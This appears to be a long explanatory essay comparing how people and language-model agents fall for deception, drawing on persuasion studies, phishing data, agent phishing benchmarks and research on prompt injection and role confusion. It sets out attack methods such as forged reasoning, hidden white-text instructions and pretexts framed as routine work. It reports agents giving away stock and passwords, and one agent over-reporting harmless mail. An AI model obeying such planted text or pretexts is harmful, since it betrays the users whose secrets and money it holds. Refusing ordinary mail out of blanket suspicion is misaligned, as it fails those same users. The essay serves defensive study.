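The human rate is plausibly zero for forged reasoning or imitation system messages, which most people would take for a glitch. But many of the attacks that succeeded against Nasr and colleagues' defences read like ordinary office notices, claiming that company procedure required some small extra step before the assistant could finish the user's task. A new employee might well comply with such a notice, particularly if the step looked harmless.

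A matched comparison could use the Arena's scenarios almost unchanged. Researchers would hire people to sort the inbox or review the code, plant the same messages, and check what the participants did and what they told the person they were working for. Each retry would need a new participant, because someone who had seen the earlier attempts would be on guard.

The test would also need many participants to compare people with the most resistant models. If 600 people each read one planted message and none obeyed it, the true human rate could still be as high as 0.5%, the same as Opus 4.5's rate in the Arena. If none obeyed, about 35 people would be enough to show that the human rate is below Gemini's 8.5%.

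Even then, reusing the Arena's attacks would favour people, because the participants had refined their messages over more than a quarter of a million attempts, all against models. A fair test would give attackers the same chance to find out what works on people.

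## Attacks optimised against people

Only a few experiments have optimised attacks against people, because trying thousands of attacks on them would take too long. Researchers have therefore usually searched for an attack that works on a stand-in, such as a neural network that imitates people's choices, and then tried it on real people.

### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this method on three simple games. They first trained a network on records of people playing a game without any manipulation, to predict each player's next choice from the earlier choices and their results. They then kept that network fixed and trained a second one to steer it by reinforcement learning, with a point for each time the simulated player chose what the researchers wanted. Finally, they used the steering network on new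 people. In two of the games, the steering network chose its next move using the prediction network's running summary of how each person had played so far.

In the first game, players chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The steering network had to make them prefer one square, the target. It also had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward the target every time. But it assigned the rewards before the player chose, so players did not see rewards assigned to the square they didn't pick.

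The prediction network learned from the records of 484 people. When the steering network played against 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. The steering network typically rewarded the target early, then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it. Some players tended to try the other square once and switch back, so the network placed a reward there just after they left.

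The players were sensible to prefer the square that had rewarded them more, and they couldn't see the rewards they had missed. The 70% figure is better evidence that people are predictable than that they are gullible.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The steering network could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the player was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The network had put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors.

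The third game was closer to a swindle. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send any amount of it to a trustee. The amount tripled on the way, and the trustee decided how much to send back. People played the investor, and the steering network, trained to keep as much money as possible, played the trustee. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and sent back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

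### The same games with language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, ran the first and third games on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They left out the self-control game. For each model, they recorded its ordinary play, trained a prediction network on it, and trained a steering network against that. These are the results for the first game, with the human figure from Dezfouli and colleagues:

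| Player | Chose the target before steering | Chose the target with steering | Gap with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | no clear preference | 70% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | −2 points |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 23 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% | 24 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 25 points |

This is close to a matched comparison. People and models made the same number of choices, and the steering networks had the same number of rewards to assign. Each attack was fitted to its own target, which is fairer than using attacks developed only on models. But people saw squares and faces, relied on memory and earned real money, while the models read a story about looking for gold on two planets, with a written record of every earlier trip.

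GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were easy to steer because, in ordinary play, they explored briefly, settled on one planet once it had given a reward, and rarely left it even after a run of failures. A steering network therefore needed only a few early rewards to fix their preference for the target planet. People switched far more often after a failure, which gave them more chances to find the rewards on the other option. GPT-3.5 also switched fairly often, and under steering it chose the target about as often as people did. But it had started with a strong preference for the non-target planet, so steering moved it by 38 points, compared with about 20 for people.

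The order changed in the trust game. The steering network earned 377 units against GPT-3.5 and 273 against people. Against Gemini 1.5 it earned only 205, less than Gemini's 224, and it also earned less than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 when it played them. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing little whatever the trustee did, but this cost them money when Zhang and colleagues paired them with a trustee trained to share the earnings equally. When people played that trustee, both sides did well.

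A model can therefore be easier to steer than a person in one game and harder to exploit in another, depending on how it tends to play. All four models are several generations old, and newer ones may play differently.

### Images altered to mislead people

Adversarial images are the best-known optimised attacks on machines, and researchers have shown them to people too. A computer stores each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The usual way to keep an attack subtle is to limit how much any of these numbers can change.

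An experiment that Elsayed and colleagues first presented in 2018 allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which is large for this kind of attack. The changes were designed to make a group of ten networks mistake one kind of object for another, such as a dog for a cat. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between the two labels. As a control, they also saw images to which the same changes had been added upside down, which creates as much visual noise but has little effect on networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the real attack raised people's error rate by an estimated four to nine percentage points over the control.

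The changes may have caused some of that increase by hiding details that people needed. Even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people made slightly more errors on the attacked images (13.5%) than on the control images (8.9%).

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. In three of these, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two copies of the same picture with different changes and had to choose which looked more like a named category. For instance, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. They chose the copy altered towards the named category about 54% to 56% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

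In the experiment that altered the copies towards two different categories, people agreed with the attack 52% of the time when the changes were only two levels. A network that had not been used to design the changes agreed 85.3% of the time. If the changes decided a share *s* of the trials and the rest were coin tosses, the rate of agreement would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. On that assumption, the changes decided 4% of the human trials and about 71% of the network's.

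The kind of error also differs, because the network changes its answer about what the picture shows, while people who had to classify a single altered picture made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. The changes influenced people mainly when the question ruled out the obvious answer, for example by asking which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and a person can answer that without seeing a cat.

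In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) examined earlier claims that people can guess the labels networks give to misleading images. For one image, a fluorescent orange curve that a network confidently called a volcano, they offered people "volcano" alongside three other things that share the same superficial feature, such as a table lamp. They argue that people's agreement with networks is weak and depends on which images and answers the experimenter picks.

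Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people are affected less. Human vision develops in a moving, three-dimensional world and serves many purposes, while the networks learned only to label still photographs. Other researchers have made networks more resistant by training them on more images or on several tasks at once, which supports this explanation. Signals in the brain also travel back and forth between areas, whereas most image networks pass them in one direction.

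But the comparison also favours people, because the changes were designed on networks. The network that gave the 85.3% figure wasn't used in the design either, but it was much more similar to the networks that were than a human brain is. Changes designed on a network closer to human vision might be more effective against people. When people chose between changes from two kinds of network, they more often picked those from the kind that relies more on shape, as human vision does. In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo designed changes using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. These changes were still small, but they disrupted people's judgments far more than changes from standard networks did.

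### AI systems that persuade people

Conversation is a more practical way to influence people than altered pixels, and recent experiments have compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. These experiments test how much more people give way to a stronger persuader, but they do not compare how easily people and models are persuaded. Persuasion is also not always a trick, since someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate arguments has not been deceived.

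Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, or £10 in the case of the random online workers. The shifts below are relative to a chat about something unrelated:

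| Human persuader | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI average.

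The AI's main advantage was that it wrote faster and at greater length. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

They attribute the advantage to the number of checkable claims the AI could fit into a conversation, which fell from about 37 to about 12 under these limits. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But it probably isn't the full explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five with coaching. The limited AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them.

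People were poor at noticing when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. This fits people's poor record in lie-detection experiments. A persuader can therefore invent evidence with little loss of trust or persuasiveness during the conversation.

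The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity. After a conversation about the charity, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading would not matter to an attacker who needs only one payment or one password.

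*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion meant to mislead. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard model had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

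True arguments had some advantage over false ones. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 8% of those who heard the case for one. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, reduced belief by 17.7 points and left people slightly more sceptical than at the start. They had also just learned that the AI had misled them, so the facts may not explain the whole reduction. Without that correction, people had little sense that anything was wrong. They rated the model's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI increased more, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

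These participants were open to persuasion, because Costello and colleagues had asked them for theories they were uncertain about. Firm sceptics might have changed their beliefs much less. A simple instruction to use only accurate information greatly reduced the model's ability to increase belief.

Manipulative techniques may matter less than one would expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on questions of policy, finance and health. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success.

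### Real resistance and the cost of searching

In the game with two squares, most of people's resistance appears to be real. The researchers could train the steering network on a simulated player for as long as they liked. Choosing the best version alone took 324,000 simulated games (162 candidates at 2,000 games each), far too many to run with volunteers. The simulated player still chose the target only 76.4% of the time, not much more than the 70% for real people. Further optimisation against the same simulated player would probably have gained little.

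People's habit of trying the other square protected them in that game. They also differ from one another, and the prediction network had to cover hundreds of players, while each model's network had to imitate only one system. An attack fitted to a single well-studied person might therefore work better. Fit clearly matters, because a steering network trained against a standard learning algorithm got simulated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

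For images, the difficulty of searching for attacks explains more of the gap between people and models. The changes that barely affected people came from searches on networks that see differently from people, and changes from networks that see more like people worked better. Human vision must still be sturdier than the networks in these tests, because changes designed on other networks could fool a network while people still recognised the object.

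Human resistance is least certain in conversation, because nobody has yet published a thorough search for the most persuasive approaches. In Hackenburg's and Costello's experiments, models changed people's opinions even though they followed fixed instructions and weren't trained on the participants' reactions. Hackenburg's models did this better than champion debaters. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks on models had up to 800 scored tries per case. An attacker can't reset a person and try again, but fraudsters run a slower version of the same search by trying their stories on many victims.

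None of these experiments made people do anything drastic. The stakes were a few cents, a £1 bonus or an opinion, and ethics committees would not allow much more. We therefore don't know whether a longer search would find words that make an ordinary person do something drastic, such as hand over the cash drawer, or whether no such words exist for most people.

A better search is becoming practical because researchers now have large collections of conversations scored by how much each one changed the listener's views. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the rest, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use the scored transcripts to train a more persuasive model.

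## Phishing, fraud and false pretexts outside the laboratory

Employers often send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The recipients are at work and don't know which messages are tests, so these exercises are closer to real deception than a game played for a few cents. Most of the evidence on people comes from these exercises and from fraud statistics. There is much less evidence on agents, and it consists of benchmarks with simulated inboxes and a few incidents that companies and journalists have chosen to describe.

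### How often employees click

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed eight months of these exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Each month, the 19,789 employees received one of ten fake phishing emails, and they failed the test if they clicked the link. The click rate depended heavily on the subject:

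| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared documents (three versions) | 9.0–9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The two emails about accounts and passwords, which resemble textbook phishing, fooled almost nobody, but nearly a third of recipients clicked on news about their holidays. The slides for *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a Black Hat talk on the same experiment, include the line "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A human click rate therefore means little unless we know which email produced it.

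Employees clicked on an average of 12.7% of the phishing emails, but 56% clicked at least once in the eight months. If everyone had the same independent chance of clicking each time, about 64% would have done so. The actual figure is probably lower because some targets are harder to trick than others. Repeated attacks on models also succeed less often than this formula predicts, probably for the same reason. Still, hundreds of employees who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

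Training barely helped. Four-fifths of the employees were in groups that saw a lesson after clicking, while the rest saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. How recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Over half the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, although people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

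In an earlier experiment, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could even make people more susceptible. They found that employee reports of suspicious emails did work as a defence. The reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, so one alert person can protect colleagues who would have clicked.

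### Fraud that victims report

Official statistics cover successful deceptions that somebody reported. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, put reported losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), that was 26% more than in 2024. Phishing and spoofing produced the most complaints, 191,561, but investment fraud cost far more, with losses of $8.6 billion across 72,984 complaints, or about $118,000 per complaint.

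Several of the most costly crimes depend on a pretext. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, and victims reported losing $3 billion this way. Criminals who posed as government officials took another $798 million.

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, separately received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. It told Congress that it had received more than a million reports about impostors. The FBI and FTC totals can't be added, because a victim may report the same fraud to both.

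These frauds are mostly about money, but a pretext can also get people to do things they would normally find unthinkable. According to Schneier and Raghavan's essay on Schneier on Security, a telephone hoaxer in the 1990s and 2000s posed as a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Workers would normally consult a manager about an odd request, so the hoax defeated the restaurants' procedures as well as the managers' own judgment.

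Laboratory experiments leave open whether words alone can make ordinary people do something drastic. The hoax shows that they can for some people, but not how many, because there is no reliable count of the managers who hung up.

### Email agents and an attacker that learns

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether email agents fall for realistic phishing. Each agent acted as an inbox assistant, reading one email at a time and choosing an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, clicking a link or providing information. It could also draft a reply, but nothing was sent. The emails asked for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. They contained no commands to ignore earlier instructions and no fake system messages, so the study tested pretexts rather than prompt injection.

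All six agents in the first experiment handled every phishing email from older public collections safely. Tan and colleagues then built an attacker that learned from each agent's behaviour. One model wrote the emails from a set of written instructions, and a second model changed those instructions one edit at a time over 25 rounds. A third model rejected versions whose emails were unrealistic. An edit survived only if it raised this score:

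*J* = 0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.3*C* + 0.2(1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *D* is the share of phishing emails that the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from, and *C* is the share where it complied by clicking, giving information or drafting an unsafe reply. *F*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the agent separated phishing from harmless emails. The formula gives more weight to emails that escape detection than to those that obtain the secret. A real thief would reverse those weights, so a search aimed only at compliance might do better.

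| Agent | Complied, first version | Complied, optimised version | Set aside, optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% | 58.3% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Detection and compliance need separate measures. GPT-5.4, for example, let through more than half of the optimised emails but rarely gave the attacker anything.

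The rates in this table are rough because each comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so one email changes a rate by eight or nine points. They also match the results of the round that the search selected as the best of 25. Because the rounds are noisy, this selection tends to pick a lucky one, which makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they are.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Tan and colleagues took the instructions optimised against each of the six agents, plus a seventh set based on an analysis of which kinds of persuasion had worked, and used them to write one batch of emails each. They then gave all seven batches to nine agents that had played no part in the search. Adding up the batches gives 82 phishing emails and 58 harmless ones per agent:

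| Agent | Complied with phishing | Reported harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 17% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49% | 0% |
| Qwen-Max | 79% | 0% |

The agents fall into two groups, with few in between. Some of the resistance came from general suspicion, since Grok 4.6 also reported two in five harmless emails, which would soon annoy anyone who relied on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a better balance, as it was rarely tricked and reported few harmless emails.

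The paper's headline detection rates are less informative because archiving a phishing email counts as detecting it. In the batch from the seventh set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 archived all 11 phishing emails, but also all nine harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite archived seven of the nine harmless emails and only one of the 11 phishing emails. It may have archived emails that needed no response and acted on those that contained a request.

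Emails that presented the request as part of work already under way worked best on the agents, while urgency and appeals to authority made them more careful. The statistical links were weak, but a small follow-up test gave a similar result. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appeal to earlier commitments with authority and urgency, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 set aside every phishing email. The agents seem to recognise the familiar signs of a scam but miss one that arrives as a calm request from an apparent colleague. The results for hospital employees were similar, in that password warnings failed and a routine notice about holidays succeeded.

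### A password company's test

In February 2026, the password-management company 1Password published a benchmark called SCAM. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which agents had simulated email, a web browser and a vault of passwords. The user made ordinary requests and never asked the agent to look for threats.

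Eight models ran each scenario three times. Their average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 opened a link to an imitation of the company's login page and submitted the user's real password. It then warned that the address looked fake.

After the models received about 1,200 words of security advice, their scores rose to between 95% and 99%. Critical failures, such as giving away a password, fell from 287 to 10 across all the runs. (The introduction to the post gives different totals, 65 and 2, and mentions six models instead of eight.)

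1Password sells password management products, so it has an interest in showing that agents need help with passwords. It also wrote both the test and the advice. The advice doesn't name any scenario, but it includes checking who controls a web address before opening it and reading material before sharing it. Failing to take these precautions is exactly what went wrong in two of the scenarios Meller describes. The post also doesn't report how often the advised models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from blanket suspicion like that seen in AgentPhishing.

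The safety score also counts failures that involved no deception, so it doesn't measure how often deception succeeds. In the one scenario that every model failed, nobody tried to trick the agent. A user asked it to forward meeting notes that contained passwords, and a busy human assistant might well have forwarded them too.

### Can the inboxes be compared?

The employees' 12.7% and the 0% to 79% for agents in AgentPhishing are not directly comparable because they count different things. A hospital employee failed by clicking a link, which is a smaller mistake than sending someone a password, so the comparison makes people look worse. But the human rate also includes people who never opened the email, while every agent had to read every message, and this makes people look better.

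The emails also differed. The AgentPhishing emails were revised over 25 rounds in response to what the agents did, whereas the hospital's emails were not revised in this way. Many of the AgentPhishing emails also referred to earlier meetings or agreements that had never happened. A person in the same job would probably have been harder to fool with this pretext, because they could remember that there was no such meeting, while the agents had only the email in front of them. Giving the agents a calendar and past correspondence might remove much of this disadvantage.

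Despite these differences, the results support a few cautious conclusions. Qwen-Max complied more than twice as often as employees clicked on the most effective hospital email, and a typical office worker seems very unlikely to hand over secrets at that rate. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did not comply with any of the 82 emails, which suggests a true rate below about 4% for each on emails like these. They could be safer than people, but the human rate for the same emails is unknown.

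The effects of advice are just as hard to compare. Written guidance raised the models' scores by 6 to 60 points, but training lowered the employees' click rate by less than two points. The models had the guidance in front of them during the task, while many employees closed the training page immediately and received the next fake email a month later.

Researchers could easily turn UC San Diego Health's experiment into a matched comparison of employees and language-model agents. They could randomly assign copies of the same inboxes to both groups, send them the same emails, and record clicks and disclosed passwords separately.

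### Agents that fell for a story

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's account of the experiment, Project Vend, describes how employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and some free goods. One employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

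A human shopkeeper would probably have held out longer, particularly with their own money at stake, but this is a judgment from ordinary experience, because nobody ran the same shop with a person in charge. The customers also knew the shop was an experiment and had every reason to see what they could get away with.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal went further when a similar agent ran a vending machine in their newsroom later that year. By the newspaper's account, one reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it began giving away its stock. After the developers added a second agent as its boss, the journalists forged company documents suspending the boss's authority, and prices dropped to zero again. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

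A shop assistant would not believe they were a piece of Soviet equipment, but a new employee who had never met the board might have believed the forged instructions. Forged instructions from senior management do fool office workers, as the $3 billion lost to business email compromise shows.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to help attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

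People have fallen for a similar pretext. The criminal group FIN7 recruited technical staff through front companies that posed as security firms, and some of those recruits may not have known whom they were working for. But a professional tester would normally expect written permission from the target and could ask to speak to the client, while Claude had much less chance to check. The pretext might therefore have worked on some people, but perhaps not for 30 targets without anyone asking for that permission.

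In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A single refusal is weak evidence about maintainers in general, and a similar real attack has succeeded. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in 2024, someone spent more than two years contributing to a widely used compression tool while other accounts, probably fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually shared control, perhaps swayed more by the contributor's patience than by the fake identities, and the contributor added a backdoor into the systems that used the tool.

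### Why incident counts can't measure the gap

The fraud figures can't give a success rate because they don't include the number of attempts. The 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing would amount to about one for every ten deceptive messages if criminals sent two million, but about one for every 10,000 if they sent two billion. The rise in reported losses also doesn't show that people became easier to fool, since criminals may have sent more messages or chosen richer victims.

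Many successful attacks also go unrecorded. An unknown number of victims never report them, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. Some victims don't realize they were tricked. In the hospital experiment, employees in the untrained group who clicked saw only an error page, and most would have had no reason to think about it again.

Reports about agents are selective in a different way. Companies can see their agents' logs but choose what to publish, and newspapers are unlikely to cover an agent that worked correctly. Failures by agents are still new enough to make news, while an employee clicking a bad link is routine. A list of published cases would therefore overstate how often agents are fooled.

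Even complete records would cover people and agents doing different jobs. People control life savings and company accounts, and a fraudster can spend months winning their trust, while the newsroom agent controlled a snack budget. An agent that handles email for thousands of customers could face far more fraud attempts in a day than any one of those customers would. If companies put more agents in charge of money, incidents involving agents could rise even while each agent becomes harder to trick.

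## How models confuse text they read with instructions they should follow

A stranger might message a human office assistant or an email agent to ask for a copy of the latest invoice. The human has several ways to tell that the request did not come from the employer. The agent has to work this out from the text it receives and whatever its training taught it about who has authority.

### From an inbox to a single sequence

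Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, from an outsider, includes a line asking whoever handles the inbox to forward the latest invoice to the sender.

Before the model can respond, the scaffold gathers the developer's standing instructions (the system text), the user's request and the emails, which a mail tool has fetched. It puts *role markers* around each passage to label it as system, user or tool text, and joins everything into one sequence of tokens. The model then gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens so far:

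*P*(*x*<sub>n+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>)

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from material to read. Suppose a model is asked to summarize an email that contains a hostile line telling it to forward an invoice. The opening words of a summary and a command to forward the invoice are both possible continuations, and the hostile line makes the second more likely. The markers that label each part of the text by role are tokens too, and they have only as much influence as training has given them.

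Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared this situation to a computer that runs every program with full administrative powers. To fix this, they trained models to rank instructions by source, with the system text above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. When a web page contained harmful instructions, for example, they trained the model to give the same answer it would have given without them.

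Ordinary training data also teach this ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in the conversations models learn from, the replies nearly always follow the system text. Correct labelling is therefore essential, because if a faulty scaffold puts a stranger's email under the user's marker, the model's training makes it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that email.

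OpenAI's researchers have since written the ranking as a precise rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with *B*<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of replies that role *i* would accept, then:

- *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub>, if at least one reply is in both sets
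- *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub>, otherwise

If the system text forbids sending files to outsiders, the model can't forward the invoice, so under the rule it should ignore the stranger's request. But if the email had asked for the summary to end with a rhyme, the rule, taken literally, would require the model to add one, because a rhyme breaks no instruction from the developer or the user. The ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish whether an email may give instructions at all. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming that models should ignore every instruction they find in a web page or a tool's output.

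Models follow the ranking unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study by employees of a security company, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models kept to the system text in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored every instruction planted in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B ignored only 5.4%. The study used fixed attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show that Opus would withstand an attacker who adapts.

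The models ignored 94.0% of planted instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to change the language of the reply. Both kinds came from the same low-ranking source, so the models seem to have responded to how harmful a request looked as well as to where it came from.

### What a human assistant knows about the sender

A human assistant usually receives these messages by different routes. The employer asks for the summary in person or from a familiar account, while the stranger's letter comes in the post under an unfamiliar name. Even if the letter imitates the employer's phrasing perfectly, it still comes from a stranger. The assistant remembers who said what and can phone the employer if something seems odd.

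People lose much of this advantage when messages from their employer and from strangers arrive in the same inbox, which makes business email compromise possible. An email agent is in a similar position on every task, and it usually can't phone anyone to check a message.

The agent may also read text that a person would not see. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Michael Bargury, who hid about 300 words of instructions in a shared document, in white text at the smallest font size. A person reading the document would have seen what looked like a company's policy on meetings, with no hostile instruction to resist. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, the hidden text redirected it to search the user's files for access keys.

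### How models represent who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines which role models internally assign to a piece of text. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers that depends partly on the text before it. Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text inside five role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from those numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the markers.

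They first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text was enough for the probe to identify it as reasoning, regardless of how it was labelled.

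The same thing happened in all four models probed. Text that sounded like a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even when its markers identified it as tool output. A model can therefore internally represent a stranger's email as a request from the user if it sounds like one.

To test whether this confusion leads to successful attacks, Ye and colleagues placed the same hostile command in web pages with 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when the probe rated it most like user text. The framings with the highest ratings simply claimed that the text came from the user.

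Forged reasoning, the most successful technique in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, exploits the same confusion. In Ye and colleagues' tests on six OpenAI models, the models complied with harmful requests about 60% of the time when forged reasoning was used, compared with 0–4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. In the experiment that Willison described, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, but changing the style removed most of the effect. The forgeries scored higher on the probe's measure of reasoning (79%) than the model's own reasoning did (68%).

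Ye and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. In one model, changing the marker from user to tool lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the marker had a small effect. They also probed only open models of moderate size, and the largest commercial models may keep roles apart more reliably.

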